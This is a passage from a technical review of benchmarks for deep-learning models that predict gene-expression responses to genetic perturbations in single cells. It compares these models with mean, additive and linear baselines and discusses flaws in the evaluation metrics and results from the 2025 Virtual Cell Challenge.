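Y is a table of expression values with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbed gene. Each entry is an average over the cells that received that perturbation. The vector b holds the average of each row, so b alone is the mean baseline. G and P hold a few numbers describing each measured gene and each perturbed gene, respectively, and W is a small matrix that links the two descriptions.

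The numbers in G come from principal component analysis of the training table. Each component is a pattern of genes that rise and fall together across perturbations, and a gene's row in G lists how strongly it follows each pattern (its loadings). Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used ten components. For P, they copied the rows of G that belong to the perturbed genes. They then had only the 100 numbers in W to fit, and used least squares with a slight penalty on large values. To predict an unseen knockdown, they used the gene's row in G as its row in P.

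For example, suppose that three genes have loadings of 1, 0.5 and −1 on a single component, and that the training data contain knockdowns of genes 1 and 3. The table shows responses as differences from the average profile b.

| Gene measured | Loading | Gene 1 knocked down | Gene 3 knocked down | Forecast for knocking down gene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
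| 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

Gene 1 has a loading of 1, so the model predicts that knocking it down produces W × 1 × (1, 0.5, −1). This equals the observed (−2, −1, 2) if W = −2. The same value fits gene 3, because −2 × −1 × (1, 0.5, −1) = (2, 1, −2). Gene 2 has a loading of 0.5, so the model predicts that knocking it down produces the mean plus −2 × 0.5 × (1, 0.5, −1), or (−1, −0.5, 1). The predicted effect is half that of gene 1 because gene 2 follows gene 1 at half strength when other genes are perturbed.

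The inference assumes that genes that respond similarly also have similar effects on other genes. This is often reasonable in a cell, for instance when two genes make parts of the same molecular machine, but it can be quite wrong. If gene 1 controls gene 2, but gene 2 controls nothing, gene 2's expression will still fall whenever gene 1's does, and gene 2 will have a loading of 0.5. Knocking down gene 2 would leave genes 1 and 3 at their normal levels, so the forecast would fail for much the same reason that the slope on feature A failed in the linear example.

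A review of the preprint on PREreview accurately describes the model as predicting effects "from the correlation structure of the training data". Each column of the training table is a perturbation, so the correlations describe how genes vary together when experimenters knock down one gene after another. W also comes from measured responses. The linear model therefore uses correlations across a few hundred interventions to predict the effects of new ones, rather than forecasting them from undisturbed behaviour.

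None of the deep models consistently outperformed either the linear model or the mean baseline. The comparison left out scFoundation, because most of the genes it needs were missing from the data, and CPA, because it isn't designed for unseen genes.

The developers' papers reported that their models outperformed baselines, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suspect that some of those baselines were easy to beat. For example, the linear model in scGPT's own benchmark appears to have predicted no change for any unseen perturbation.

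### What kind of pretraining helped

A deep model might learn useful information about genes but lose it in the step that produces the prediction. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested this by putting *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each gene inside a network, into the linear model. They used the gene embeddings of scGPT and scFoundation for G, and an embedding made from the Gene Ontology annotations in GEARS for P.

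With these embeddings, the linear model did at least as well as the full scGPT and GEARS models. The embeddings from scGPT and scFoundation also let it beat the mean baseline, so they contain some relevant information. But they did not consistently improve on a G and P calculated from the training table. The paper concludes that pretraining on atlases, which are large public collections of single-cell data, gave only a small benefit over random embeddings.

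The linear model worked much better when Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues calculated P from a separate set of perturbations, and it then consistently outperformed everything else. They took P from the RPE1 screen to predict K562, and from the K562 screen to predict RPE1 and the Adamson data.

In the three-gene example, taking P from another cell line can reverse the forecast. Suppose that someone has knocked down all three genes in that cell line, and that the responses score 1, −0.8 and −1 on the main component there. Genes 1 and 3 still give W = −2. The forecast for gene 2 is now the mean plus −2 × −0.8 × (1, 0.5, −1), or (1.6, 0.8, −1.6), which points the opposite way from the forecast based on loadings. The model now uses a measurement of gene 2's effect in the other cell line instead of inferring the effect from genes similar to gene 2.

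"Unseen" therefore has a weaker meaning here. The model had no data on the gene's effect in the dataset at hand, but it did have data on the same gene's effect in other cells. For the Adamson data, those cells were even from the same cell line, since both experiments used K562. Predictions were more accurate for genes that were more similar between K562 and RPE1, as one would expect if measured effects were carrying over.

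Pretraining on how genes vary together in millions of undisturbed cells improved predictions little, while data from perturbing the same genes in a single other experiment improved them consistently. This contrast is the paper's most important result for steering. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the foundation models learned from many tissues and laboratories while the Replogle screens share a protocol, which could explain some of the gain. Still, if correlations in ordinary cells contained most of the information needed to predict a knockdown's effects, pretraining on tens of millions of cells should have helped more.

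### Limits, objections and repetitions

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge that they used only four datasets, chosen because the developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had used them. They add that all four come from cancer cell lines, which some developers exclude from training because such cells carry so many mutations. However, RPE1 is generally regarded as an immortalised but non-cancerous line, so this applies to three of the four. They also kept perturbations that may not have worked, such as knockdowns that failed to reduce expression of their target gene.

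To reduce the risk of misusing other people's software, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues kept to the default settings as far as possible and asked the models' original developers to check the benchmark code. The CPA team sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the paper reports the results from before the correction. For UCE and scBERT, the benchmarkers entered the true expression values of the perturbed genes in the input, which could only have helped those models.

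The PREreview comments, which concern an earlier draft, are mostly about training. The reviewers could not have reproduced the fine-tuning from the description. They objected in particular to a three-day limit on training, given with no account of learning rates or stopping rules, and thought it entirely possible that the networks had overfitted. They also worried that training on individual cells gives a network identical inputs with different correct outputs. This is not a fatal problem, because ordinary regression handles such data, and a network trained on it to minimise squared error learns the average output, which is the quantity the benchmark tests. Overfitting is a more serious concern, and it cannot be settled from one paper.

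Their other main objection is that the paper uses different linear models for single genes and for pairs. The principal-component model could also have predicted pairs, and its scores on them would have been informative, but the paper doesn't report them. This omission doesn't change the finding that the networks did worse than the additive baseline, even though they were trained on every measurement it uses.

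Independent groups have since obtained similar results. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, while revising their paper, adopted the mean baseline from preprints by Kernfeld and colleagues and by Csendes and colleagues. Csendes and colleagues published theirs in 2025 as *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction*, one of several benchmarks in which deep models struggled to outperform simple baselines.

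In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) trained GEARS and scGPT ten times on each of three datasets, with default settings, and compared their predictions with the average of all perturbed cells in the training set. On Pearson delta over all genes, this mean scored 0.07 higher than GEARS and 0.10 higher than scGPT. On only the 20 genes that changed most, the differences were smaller and could be due to chance, with scGPT 0.04 above the mean and GEARS 0.03 below it. Because the training runs were repeated, the result does not depend on an unlucky run, but the test sets were fixed, so the scores are weaker evidence of how it would vary with other genes.

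Wong and colleagues then improved the mean by accounting for which gene the experiment targets. For a knockdown they set the target's activity to zero, and for an activation they set it to twice its average. They report that this "CRISPR-informed mean" outperformed both networks and several simpler neural baselines. It contains no information about how one gene affects another, so if a network performs worse, there is little evidence that it has learned such effects.

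They also found an error in the copy of the Adamson data that the GEARS team distributes and many groups have used. The copy merged three separate experiments, and some cells with several perturbed genes were labeled as unperturbed controls. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used the same file, which weakens that part of their benchmark. The other two sets of single knockdowns are unaffected, and the mean also beat both networks on the version that Wong and colleagues corrected.

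The complaint about too few datasets is now mostly out of date. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, September 2026) compares 13 methods on 25 datasets and scores them in 24 ways. The data include stem cells and immune cells taken from donors, as well as cancer cell lines. The paper uses fifteen of the datasets to test predictions for unseen single genes, and four of those to test pairs as well. It uses the other ten to test predictions of a known perturbation's effect in a new type of cell.

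For pairs of genes, Li and colleagues grouped cases by how many of the two genes were perturbed alone in the training data. When one or both were, additive and linear baselines often outperformed the more complex architectures. The foundation models again underestimated synergy. Their predictions also became less varied during fine-tuning. The longer Li and colleagues trained scGPT, the closer its predictions moved to the population average. No method consistently transferred effects to new cell types.

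PerturbNet, a deep generative model that predicts a whole population of perturbed cells, was clearly the best at identifying which genes change significantly after a perturbation. For unseen single genes, its lists of changed genes had an average overlap of 0.56 with the real lists. Most other methods failed to recover the changed genes reliably in several datasets.

This is a real success, but it is specific to identifying which genes change significantly. A statistical test for such a change depends on how much the gene varies from cell to cell as well as on its average. A method that predicts averages well but variation badly will do poorly at this task, and the simple baselines do not predict variation at all. Li and colleagues do not conclude that one architecture solves the problem. Some of their baselines were also weaker than the linear model above, because they identify each perturbed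 gene only by an arbitrary code, which holds no information about a gene that is absent from the training data.

Researchers disagree about which metrics matter most, including whether such scores matter more than average error. In their 2026 review, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues cite many benchmarks in which foundation models failed to beat simple linear baselines, but also several newer ones that find measures on which the models do better. The reviewers "feel the jury is still out on this matter."

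### Models whose developers report better results

Some more recent models come with stronger claims. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (Miladinovic, Höppe and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, the large perturbation model (LPM), developed mostly at the drug company GSK. LPM has separate embeddings for the perturbation, the quantity measured and the experimental context, such as the cell line and protocol. A small network uses them to predict a single number, the expected measurement. Because each measurement is a separate training example, LPM can learn from experiments that measured different genes, or that used drugs instead of CRISPR.

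Miladinovic and colleagues tested LPM in eight contexts, holding out some perturbations in one context at a time and training on everything else. LPM significantly outperformed GEARS, CPA, scGPT, Geneformer and a set of regressions that used gene embeddings from other sources. It also outperformed the no-change baseline. But the baselines did not include the mean or a linear model like the one above, which earlier networks had failed to outperform.

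LPM also can't predict a perturbation that is absent from all its training data, unless someone supplies an embedding for it. A gene held out in one context must therefore have been available in another, as with the borrowed P. GEARS and the regressions had data from the target context only. Miladinovic and colleagues say that extra contexts did not improve those methods, which may be true. Even so, LPM's lead reflects the extra data it had on the held-out genes as well as how it used that data. A linear model can also use such data and would have been a stronger baseline.

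They also tried to predict what each gene does in the cell from various embeddings. LPM's embeddings, which are learned from perturbations, did significantly better than those of scGPT and Geneformer, and better than those of Gene2Vec, which are learned from genes' tendency to be active together. This result also supports the contrast between atlases and perturbations.

PRESAGE takes gene embeddings from many sources and learns how much weight to give each. *Gene-embedding-based prediction and functional evaluation of perturbation expression responses with PRESAGE* reports that PRESAGE outperforms existing methods on standard error measures and on more practical tasks, such as finding perturbations with similar effects. Removing parts of the system showed that the choice of knowledge source mattered more than the complexity of the network, and that Perturb-seq data from other biological systems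 were particularly informative.

The same paper reports that accuracy stopped improving fairly soon as the training set grew, and suggests perturbing a few genes in each of many systems instead of every gene in one. LPM's accuracy, by contrast, kept rising with more perturbations in a single context. It also rose with more contexts, so both papers support using measurements from other contexts.

*TxPert*, by Wenkel, Tu and colleagues, presents the best-supported challenge, a model of the same name built at Valence Labs, part of the drug-discovery company Recursion. The model represents genes as points in a network of known relationships. A gene's embedding depends on its neighbours, so the model can use what it learns about one perturbed gene to predict the effects of perturbing another. It adds this embedding to a representation of the unperturbed cell and decodes the sum into an expression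 profile. The model has about 8 million parameters, according to Valence Labs' *Grounding Perturbation Prediction in Biological Knowledge*, while scGPT has about 50 million.

Wenkel and colleagues did compare TxPert with the baselines that are hard to beat, using the mean for unseen single genes and the additive forecast for pairs of genes already perturbed separately. By Pearson delta, TxPert beat the mean in all four cell lines they tried, while GEARS fell below it. TxPert also beat the additive baseline on the Norman pairs, which none of the seven networks in the 2025 benchmark had done.

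They also estimated how good a forecast could reasonably be by splitting the cells that received each perturbation into two halves and measuring how well the average of one half predicted the other. TxPert roughly matched this score in two cell lines, K562 and Jurkat, and came close in a third. Valence Labs later overstated this result, describing it as predicting cellular outcomes "as well as conducting real-world lab experiments". The split-half score is not an upper limit, as Wenkel and colleagues note, because halving the cells makes both averages noisier. TxPert also fell much further short of the experiment when they measured whether a forecast resembled its own perturbation more than the others.

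The prior knowledge about genes supplied to the model does contribute to these scores. Randomly rewiring the connections in STRING, a public database of relationships between genes, steadily lowered accuracy. Deleting up to 60% of the connections did much less damage, apparently because longer routes still linked the same genes. STRING was the best single source, ahead of a map that Recursion had made by perturbing genes in blood vessel cells and photographing the results, so prior knowledge can be useful even if it doesn't come only from measured perturbations. But STRING combines many kinds of evidence, including co-expression, so its success doesn't show that correlations alone would be enough. The full system, which combined STRING, the Gene Ontology and two of Recursion's maps from large perturbation screens, did best.

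TxPert fails to predict that knocking down a gene will lower that gene's own activity, which the CRISPR-informed mean gets right by definition. This is easy to correct by hand and matters little in practice, but it shows that a model's predictions can correlate well with measurements over thousands of genes and still miss the one effect known in advance.

All three sets of results come from the models' developers, and Li and colleagues' comparison of 13 methods included none of these models. Wenkel and colleagues also tuned several versions of TxPert and reported the best for each task, an advantage that a fixed average doesn't have. The most informative comparison would be with the linear model that borrows P from another screen, because it also uses perturbations measured elsewhere. Neither Wenkel and colleagues nor Miladinovic and colleagues list it among their baselines. Without it, one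 can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the deep network and how much from the additional data.

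## Why the average response is hard to beat

The mean baseline gives the same forecast for every unseen gene, so it can't help a biologist decide which gene to perturb. Yet most deep networks have failed to beat it. One reason is that perturbing different genes changes cells in similar ways. Another is that common error measures favour cautious forecasts, and some researchers think this bias explains most of the networks' poor record.

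### What perturbed cells have in common

*Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *systematic variation* for consistent differences between perturbed cells and controls, whichever gene the experimenters perturbed. Some of this variation comes from the choice of genes. Adamson and colleagues mostly targeted genes that maintain the endoplasmic reticulum, a compartment where cells fold proteins, while Norman and colleagues chose genes involved in the cell cycle and growth. Genes with related jobs tend to have related effects, so the average effect across such a set resembles the effects of many genes in it.

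Cells also have general reactions to damage. In the RPE1 screen, 46% of perturbed cells were in G1, the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of controls. Viñas Torné and colleagues attribute this to knockdowns that destabilise the chromosomes, since RPE1 cells tend to halt their cycle after such damage. The difference was much smaller in K562 cells, which lack p53, a protein involved in that response.

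The effect of perturbing gene p, measured from the controls, can be split into two parts:

Δₚ = m + sₚ

Here m is the average effect of all perturbations and sₚ is whatever is specific to p. Viñas Torné and colleagues measure systematic variation as the cosine between Δₚ and m, averaged over perturbations. It was 0.41 across ten datasets, with 0.32 for the Replogle K562 screen, 0.50 for Norman and 0.76 for Adamson. If sₚ is perpendicular to m, a cosine of 0.76 means that m makes up 58% of the squared length of Δₚ.

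This cosine is nearly the same as the mean baseline's Pearson delta, which is also a cosine but is computed after subtracting each vector's average over genes. A network that has learned only m should therefore score well on the Adamson data and poorly on K562. The networks in the study behaved much like this. Across the ten datasets, the correlation between systematic variation and Pearson delta was 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT. Their predictions for different genes also resembled each other and the mean. When the researchers removed some of the perturbed RPE1 cells so that the cell-cycle phases roughly matched those of the controls, the scores fell significantly.

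Viñas Torné and colleagues compared GEARS, scGPT and CPA with the *perturbed mean*, the average of perturbed training cells that Wong and colleagues also used. For unseen single-gene perturbations, the perturbed mean had the highest Pearson delta in every dataset. When only the 20 genes that changed most were scored, it had the highest score or tied for it in every dataset except three from Frangieh and colleagues, where scGPT scored highest. Those three datasets had notably little systematic variation.

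For pairs, they used the *matching mean*, which averages the measured profiles of the two single perturbations and substitutes the perturbed mean for any gene missing from the training data. It beat GEARS, the next best method, by 11% on Pearson delta. When both genes have measurements, the matching mean predicts a change from the controls in the same direction as the additive baseline, but half as large. Pearson delta ignores the size of the change, so the two baselines get the same score.

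### Removing the shared part

The correlation between a forecast and the truth depends heavily on whether it is computed on raw expression or on changes from control. Genes differ far more in their usual activity than in their responses to a perturbation, so the correlation on raw expression is high for almost any forecast. Suppose the standard deviation of the responses across genes is a fifth of that of the usual levels, and the two are uncorrelated. A forecast of no change then has a correlation of 0.98 with the true expression. *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.977 on raw expression for forecasts of Replogle data, but only 0.076 for the same forecasts on changes from control.

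Measuring changes from the controls removes the usual levels but not m. Viñas Torné and colleagues also remove m by measuring every change from the average of the perturbed cells. This reduced the average cosine between individual effects and the average effect from 0.41 to −0.06, and the correlation between the models' scores and systematic variation dropped to only 0.21. All the methods then scored poorly on unseen single genes, with scGPT slightly ahead of the others. On pairs where neither gene was in the training data, only scGPT and GEARS avoided negative scores.

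So the mean's high scores were not evidence that it captured anything specific to particular genes. The networks captured little gene-specific information either, and changing the reference lowered their scores too.

Viñas Torné and colleagues measured how often a forecast was closer to the true profile of its own perturbation than to the profiles of others, which they call *centroid accuracy*. On average the networks barely exceeded the perturbed mean. On K562, however, scGPT was noticeably better for genes involved in core processes such as translation and DNA replication, including the gene families that code for parts of the ribosome. It could also partly distinguish knockdowns that destabilise chromosomes from those that don't, with an area under the curve of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No other method did substantially better than chance on this task. They suggest that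 scGPT's pretraining on cell atlases may have helped. The result gives some support to learning from undisturbed cells, although it concerns coarse categories of response.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, give a sense of how much gene-specific signal a simple method can find. For each perturbation, they took the 100 genes with the largest measured responses and counted how many a method predicted would change in the right direction. On RPE1, a kernel ridge regression that represented each target gene by its protein sequence got 2.31 more genes right than the mean baseline. The gain appeared in repeated splits of the data and grew from 0.01 genes with a tenth of the training set to 2.38 with all of it. On K562, they found no detectable gain. The one neural network they tested showed no detectable difference from the mean baseline on any dataset, though they tried only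 one configuration.

The new reference has its own problems. Palla points out in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that someone has to choose which perturbations to average. Including the test perturbations leaks information about the answers into the score. Including only the training perturbations makes the score depend on the split, so results from different splits can't be compared. He also worries that relative shifts aren't what a biologist wants from a simulated experiment. Viñas Torné and colleagues note that the method works less well for weak perturbations.

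The correlation between forecast and measured effects can be inflated even when the perturbations have nothing in common. Nicol, Shivakumar and Irizarry (2026), in *Spurious correlation inflates performance in single-cell perturbation prediction*, trace this to the use of the same control cells on both sides of the comparison. If the controls happen to show too little of some gene, that gene appears to rise in both the forecast and the measurement. When two perturbations do nothing and each is measured in as many cells as there are controls, subtracting the same control average from both gives a correlation of 0.5 between their apparent effects. With a hundred times as many controls as perturbed cells, the correlation drops to about 0.01.

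### Noise, and genes that don't respond

Systematic variation can't be the whole explanation, because the mean baseline also does well on squared error, which is calculated without the controls. Viñas Torné and colleagues did not find that squared error tracked systematic variation the way Pearson delta did.

A small calculation from Huang and colleagues shows what else is involved. Suppose that someone has repeated the experiment on the very perturbation in question and obtained a noisy measurement q of its effect. They forecast a mixture of this measurement and the shared response:

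forecast = m + a(q − m)

where a is the weight on the specific measurement, from 0 to 1. The expected squared error is

(1 − a)²‖s‖² + a²V + (noise in the test data)

where ‖s‖² is the squared length of the specific effect and V is the total noise in q. Let ‖s‖² be 1 and V be 4. Predicting the mean (a = 0) costs 1, while predicting the real measurement (a = 1) costs 4. The best choice is a = 0.2, which costs 0.8. An honest repeat of the experiment does far worse than the mean, and even the best use of it improves the error by only a fifth.

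In K562 data, squared error was indeed lowest at a weight of 0.2, although Huang and colleagues warn against using this simplified formula to infer the exact amount of noise. Correlation with the test data and recall of the 20 most changed genes kept rising as the weight increased. Training a network to minimise squared error therefore favours predictions near the mean, even if the network has learned real information about a gene.

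*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect. Its *technical duplicate* baseline predicts one half of a perturbation's cells from the other half, as Wenkel and colleagues did when they evaluated TxPert. On Replogle data, with 32 cells in each half, the duplicate had a higher squared error than the mean. The duplicate should be a nearly ideal prediction of a perturbation's effect, so Mejia and colleagues conclude that the metric is at fault.

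They identify two faults in the usual measures. One is *control bias*, their name for the shift from controls that perturbed cells share, which inflates Pearson delta. They varied this shift from zero to twice its real size by replacing the real controls with artificial ones. The mean baseline's Pearson delta rose with the shift, with a correlation of 0.63 on Norman data, 0.58 on Replogle data and 0.54 in 10,000 simulated datasets.

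The other fault is *signal dilution*. Most perturbations change few genes, but squared error weights every gene equally. A prediction can therefore have a low overall error and still be wrong about every gene that responded. Mejia and colleagues took the mean baseline and corrected its values for the 25 genes most specific to each perturbation, out of 8,192. Correcting those genes supplies much of what a biologist would want to know, but they are only 0.3% of the total. Training on such a measure encourages *mode collapse*, in which a network gives almost the same output whichever gene is perturbed.

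Their remedy is a weighted mean squared error (WMSE):

WMSE = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ and x̂ᵢ are the measured and predicted activity of gene i. To get the weight wᵢ, they compare the gene's activity under this perturbation with its activity under all the others, using a t-statistic. They take the absolute value, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, square it, and divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1. They also define a weighted R², which compares the forecast's weighted error with the weighted spread of the real changes, measured from the average perturbed cell. A perfect forecast scores 1, and the mean baseline can't score above 0.

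Mejia and colleagues then retrained GEARS to minimise the weighted error, without changing its architecture. On the Norman pairs, its median weighted R² rose from −0.068 to 0.555, not far below the technical duplicate, and its predictions varied much more between perturbations. But the training data included every single-gene perturbation, and the comparison left out the additive baseline, which is the relevant baseline for pairs.

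The gain was smaller for unseen genes in the Replogle data. GEARS overtook the mean when the test included only the 5% of perturbations that changed the most genes. *Needles in the Haystack* (2026) makes the same argument about dilution and reports that weighted training also improved several other families of models on independent metrics.

### Scoring between two controls

In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) take the argument further by proposing to test the metrics before the models. A negative control is a forecast that contains no information about the particular perturbation, such as the mean. A positive control is a forecast that should be very good, and they introduce a new one, the *interpolated duplicate*. A metric that barely separates the two controls, or ranks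 them in the wrong order, is of little use for judging a model that falls between them. They measure each metric's calibration with the *dynamic range fraction*.

One study examined 13 metrics on 14 datasets. Squared error and Pearson delta were often poorly calibrated, while weighted and rank-based metrics were consistently better calibrated. On the well-calibrated metrics, deep models outperformed the mean, the no-change baseline and linear models, and in some cases the additive baseline on pairs.

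Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), who co-wrote the original benchmark, replied to these proposals in a talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*. They accept that systematic effects raise the mean's Pearson delta and that noise can dominate an error computed over all genes. But every alternative they compare has a drawback. Measuring from the perturbed average is more robust, but it is harder to interpret, and it is unclear what a good baseline would be. Centroid accuracy depends on how similar the perturbations in the test are to each other. Restricting the score to the genes that changed most emphasises real effects, but it "lacks all negative examples".

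That last objection largely applies to the weighted error too. Because the weights are squared, a gene with a tenth of the largest t-statistic gets about a hundredth of the weight. A network could wrongly predict changes in many unresponsive genes and its weighted error would barely rise. Someone planning an experiment doesn't know in advance which genes will respond, so these false alarms would waste their time. On the other hand, a metric on which the mean scores better than an actual repeat of the experiment clearly doesn't measure what biologists care about, and the success of weighted training shows that some of the networks' failure came from their training objective.

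Neither side defends Pearson delta from controls as a fair test of gene-specific knowledge or treats squared error over all genes as adequate. They disagree about whether doing well on the remaining metrics is enough to say that deep models work. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze would rather see models predict outcomes with an obvious use, such as how fast cells multiply or how strongly they contract. Viñas Torné and colleagues also want evaluation to focus on biological questions that the predictions could help answer.

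*Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results by measuring, for each perturbation separately, how much of the range between the controls a simple baseline covers. Across nine datasets, baselines nearly solved about 40% of the cases and made little progress on about 30%, the resistant cases. scGPT, GEARS and PRESAGE beat the baselines specifically on the resistant ones, where they recovered which genes respond and in which direction, but not by how much. Resistant perturbations were mostly those whose effects differed from the dataset average. An overall score can hide these gains because it also counts the many perturbations that the average already predicted well enough.

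### Better simple baselines

A strong baseline is still necessary when the metric changes. *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines* (Sun, Zhu and Chen, 2026) studied the simpler task of predicting whether a gene's activity changes, or whether it goes up or down. Its *majority vote* baseline predicts the most common answer for each measured gene, regardless of which gene was perturbed. This was right 62–80% of the time on curated benchmarks from four cell lines. It did much worse on the full, unfiltered data, so the curation had made the task look easier than it is.

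A nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the perturbed genes with the most similar embeddings and copies their responses, matched methods built on large language models on the unfiltered data. It was also competitive with advanced deep generative models at transferring predictions from one cell line to another. Unlike the majority vote, it uses the identity of the perturbed gene, so a complex model that only equals it has learned something specific to the gene but has gained nothing from its complexity.

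*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, all with default settings, on six datasets of single knockdowns. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) that used Gene Ontology annotations did best overall, followed by one that used gene embeddings from scFoundation. Both did better than GEARS, LPM and the linear model from the 2025 benchmark, so a linear model's performance is not the upper limit.

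The pitfall in their title affects tests of which genes change significantly. Such a test needs a group of cells, but many models produce only one profile, so evaluators copy it until there are enough rows. Because the copies are identical, even tiny predicted changes come out as significant. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the copying multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6. In their experiments, 67% of predicted changes passed the significance threshold. The inflation matters most for long lists of genes. When they lengthened the list from 50 genes to the maximum, a different model had the best precision in 87% of the comparisons.

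### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

A public competition tested many of these ideas on data the entrants had not seen. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the institute measured about 300,000 H1 human embryonic stem cells, around 1,000 for each of 300 gene knockdowns. It chose genes whose effects ranged from dramatic to subtle, and a cell type unlike the cancer lines in most training data. More than 1,200 teams submitted results, and over 300 made final entries.

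The organisers combined three metrics. Mean absolute error is the average size of the mistake over all genes. The *differential expression score* measures how well a forecast identifies which genes go up and which go down. The *perturbation discrimination score* ranks the real effects of all the perturbations by their distance from the forecast for one of them, and is higher when that perturbation's real effect is nearer the top. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The mean baseline always gets 0.5 because it gives the same forecast for every perturbation, so their real effects can't all rank near the top.

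Almost all entries did worse than the baseline on absolute error. The rules did not penalize this, so leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics.

The discrimination score also rewarded larger forecasts. Suppose perturbation A changes two genes by (4, 0) and B changes them by (0, 1). The Challenge measured distance by adding up the absolute differences.

| Forecast for A | Distance to A | Distance to B | Closest |
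|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | B |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 3 | A |
| (10, 0) | 6 | 11 | A |

All three forecasts point in the right direction. The first fails because B's effect is weak, so it is close to any small forecast. The last passes even though it is far too large. Its absolute error is 6, while a forecast of no change would have an error of 4. A team could therefore improve its discrimination score by exaggerating its forecasts, but its absolute error would get worse.

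Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*. As the forecasts grow, differences in strength between perturbations matter less, and the ranking comes to depend on whether the forecast has the right signs for the genes that change most. They used effects measured in K562, a leukaemia line, as forecasts for 115 of the knockdowns in H1 stem cells. The score was barely above 0.5 with the Challenge's distance and close to 0.8 with cosine similarity, which ignores length. Giving each forecast the correct length did not help, because weak perturbations still tended to rank as the closest matches. They suggest using cosine similarity, or fixing the length of every forecast as a stricter test. Their comparison also shows that the direction of a measured effect carries over fairly well from K562 to H1.

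They entered the Challenge and came third. Their statistical model combined measured effects from several other cell lines, giving more weight to similar lines, and then scaled up the result to suit the discrimination score. The winning team, from the company BioMap Research, combined a pretrained single-cell model with protein embeddings and public perturbation data. It also used plain statistics as inputs, namely each gene's average expression and how often it changes significantly in the training set. The team told the organisers that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on differential expression and absolute error. To meet the requirements of the differential expression test, the team repeated its outputs, a practice that Panagopoulos and colleagues later criticised.

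Partway through the competition, the organisers added a prize for the best average rank on seven metrics among the leading entries. Altos Labs won it with a generative model pretrained on about 7 million cells, some of them from the company's own perturbation screens. A deep model can therefore do well without being tuned to a single score, but the prize ranked entries against each other, not against a baseline.

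The Arc Institute concluded that models "are not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics", but it saw significant progress in telling perturbations apart and in identifying the genes whose expression changes. Hybrids of deep learning and statistical features outperformed pure neural networks, and the choice of loss function mattered as much as the architecture.

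## Predicting perturbed cells from unperturbed ones

Almost every forecast described so far used measured perturbations, either of other genes in the same cells or of the same gene in other cells. A stricter test is to predict the effects of a knockdown from unperturbed cells alone. This is the closest biological counterpart to predicting the effects of steering from feature correlations.

### Guessing which genes will change

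Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, ran such a test on the K562 knockdowns of Replogle and colleagues. This was easier than forecasting a full expression profile, because a predictor only had to identify the genes that would change. A gene counted as changed if the difference after the knockdown was statistically significant and large enough. For each knockdown, Kendiukhov's first predictor scored every other gene by its correlation with the knocked-down gene across 2,000 control cells.

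The measure of success was the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen changed gene has a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Suppose a knockdown changes two genes out of five. The changed genes have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the others have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The changed gene has the higher score in five of the six pairs of a changed and an unchanged gene, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

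Correlation had a mean AUROC of 0.696 across 151 knockdowns. Kendiukhov tried 27 combinations of the number of control cells, the number of genes and the size of change required, and the AUROC stayed between 0.62 and 0.76. So the way genes vary together in undisturbed cells contains information about what a knockdown will change.

The second predictor came from Geneformer, a transformer pretrained on about 30 million cells. Its tokens are genes, and its attention weights set how much the model draws on one gene when it processes another. Biologists have used large weights as evidence that one gene regulates another. Kendiukhov took the weights from layer 13, having chosen that layer in advance on separate data from brain tissue. Over 280 knockdowns, the weights predicted no better than correlations computed from the control cells, scoring 0.704 against 0.703.

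Both did much worse than statistics that ignore which gene was knocked down. Ranking genes by their variance gave an AUROC of 0.881. Average expression and the dropout rate, which is the share of cells in which sequencing detects none of a gene's RNA, also scored above 0.8. The variance ranking is the same whichever gene the experimenters knock down. Like the mean baseline, it picks out the genes that tend to change after any perturbation.

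| Predictor | AUROC in K562 | AUROC in RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Geneformer's attention weights | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Variance, average and dropout rate together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change on adding correlation to these three | −0.002 | −0.0006 |
| Change on adding attention to these three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

### Informative but redundant

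The last rows of the table come from logistic regressions on pairs of a knocked-down gene and a measured gene, with 559,720 pairs in K562 and 3.8 million in RPE1. Kendiukhov fitted the regressions on some knockdowns and tested them on others, so the combined scores use a little interventional data. The scores for correlation, attention and variance alone use none.

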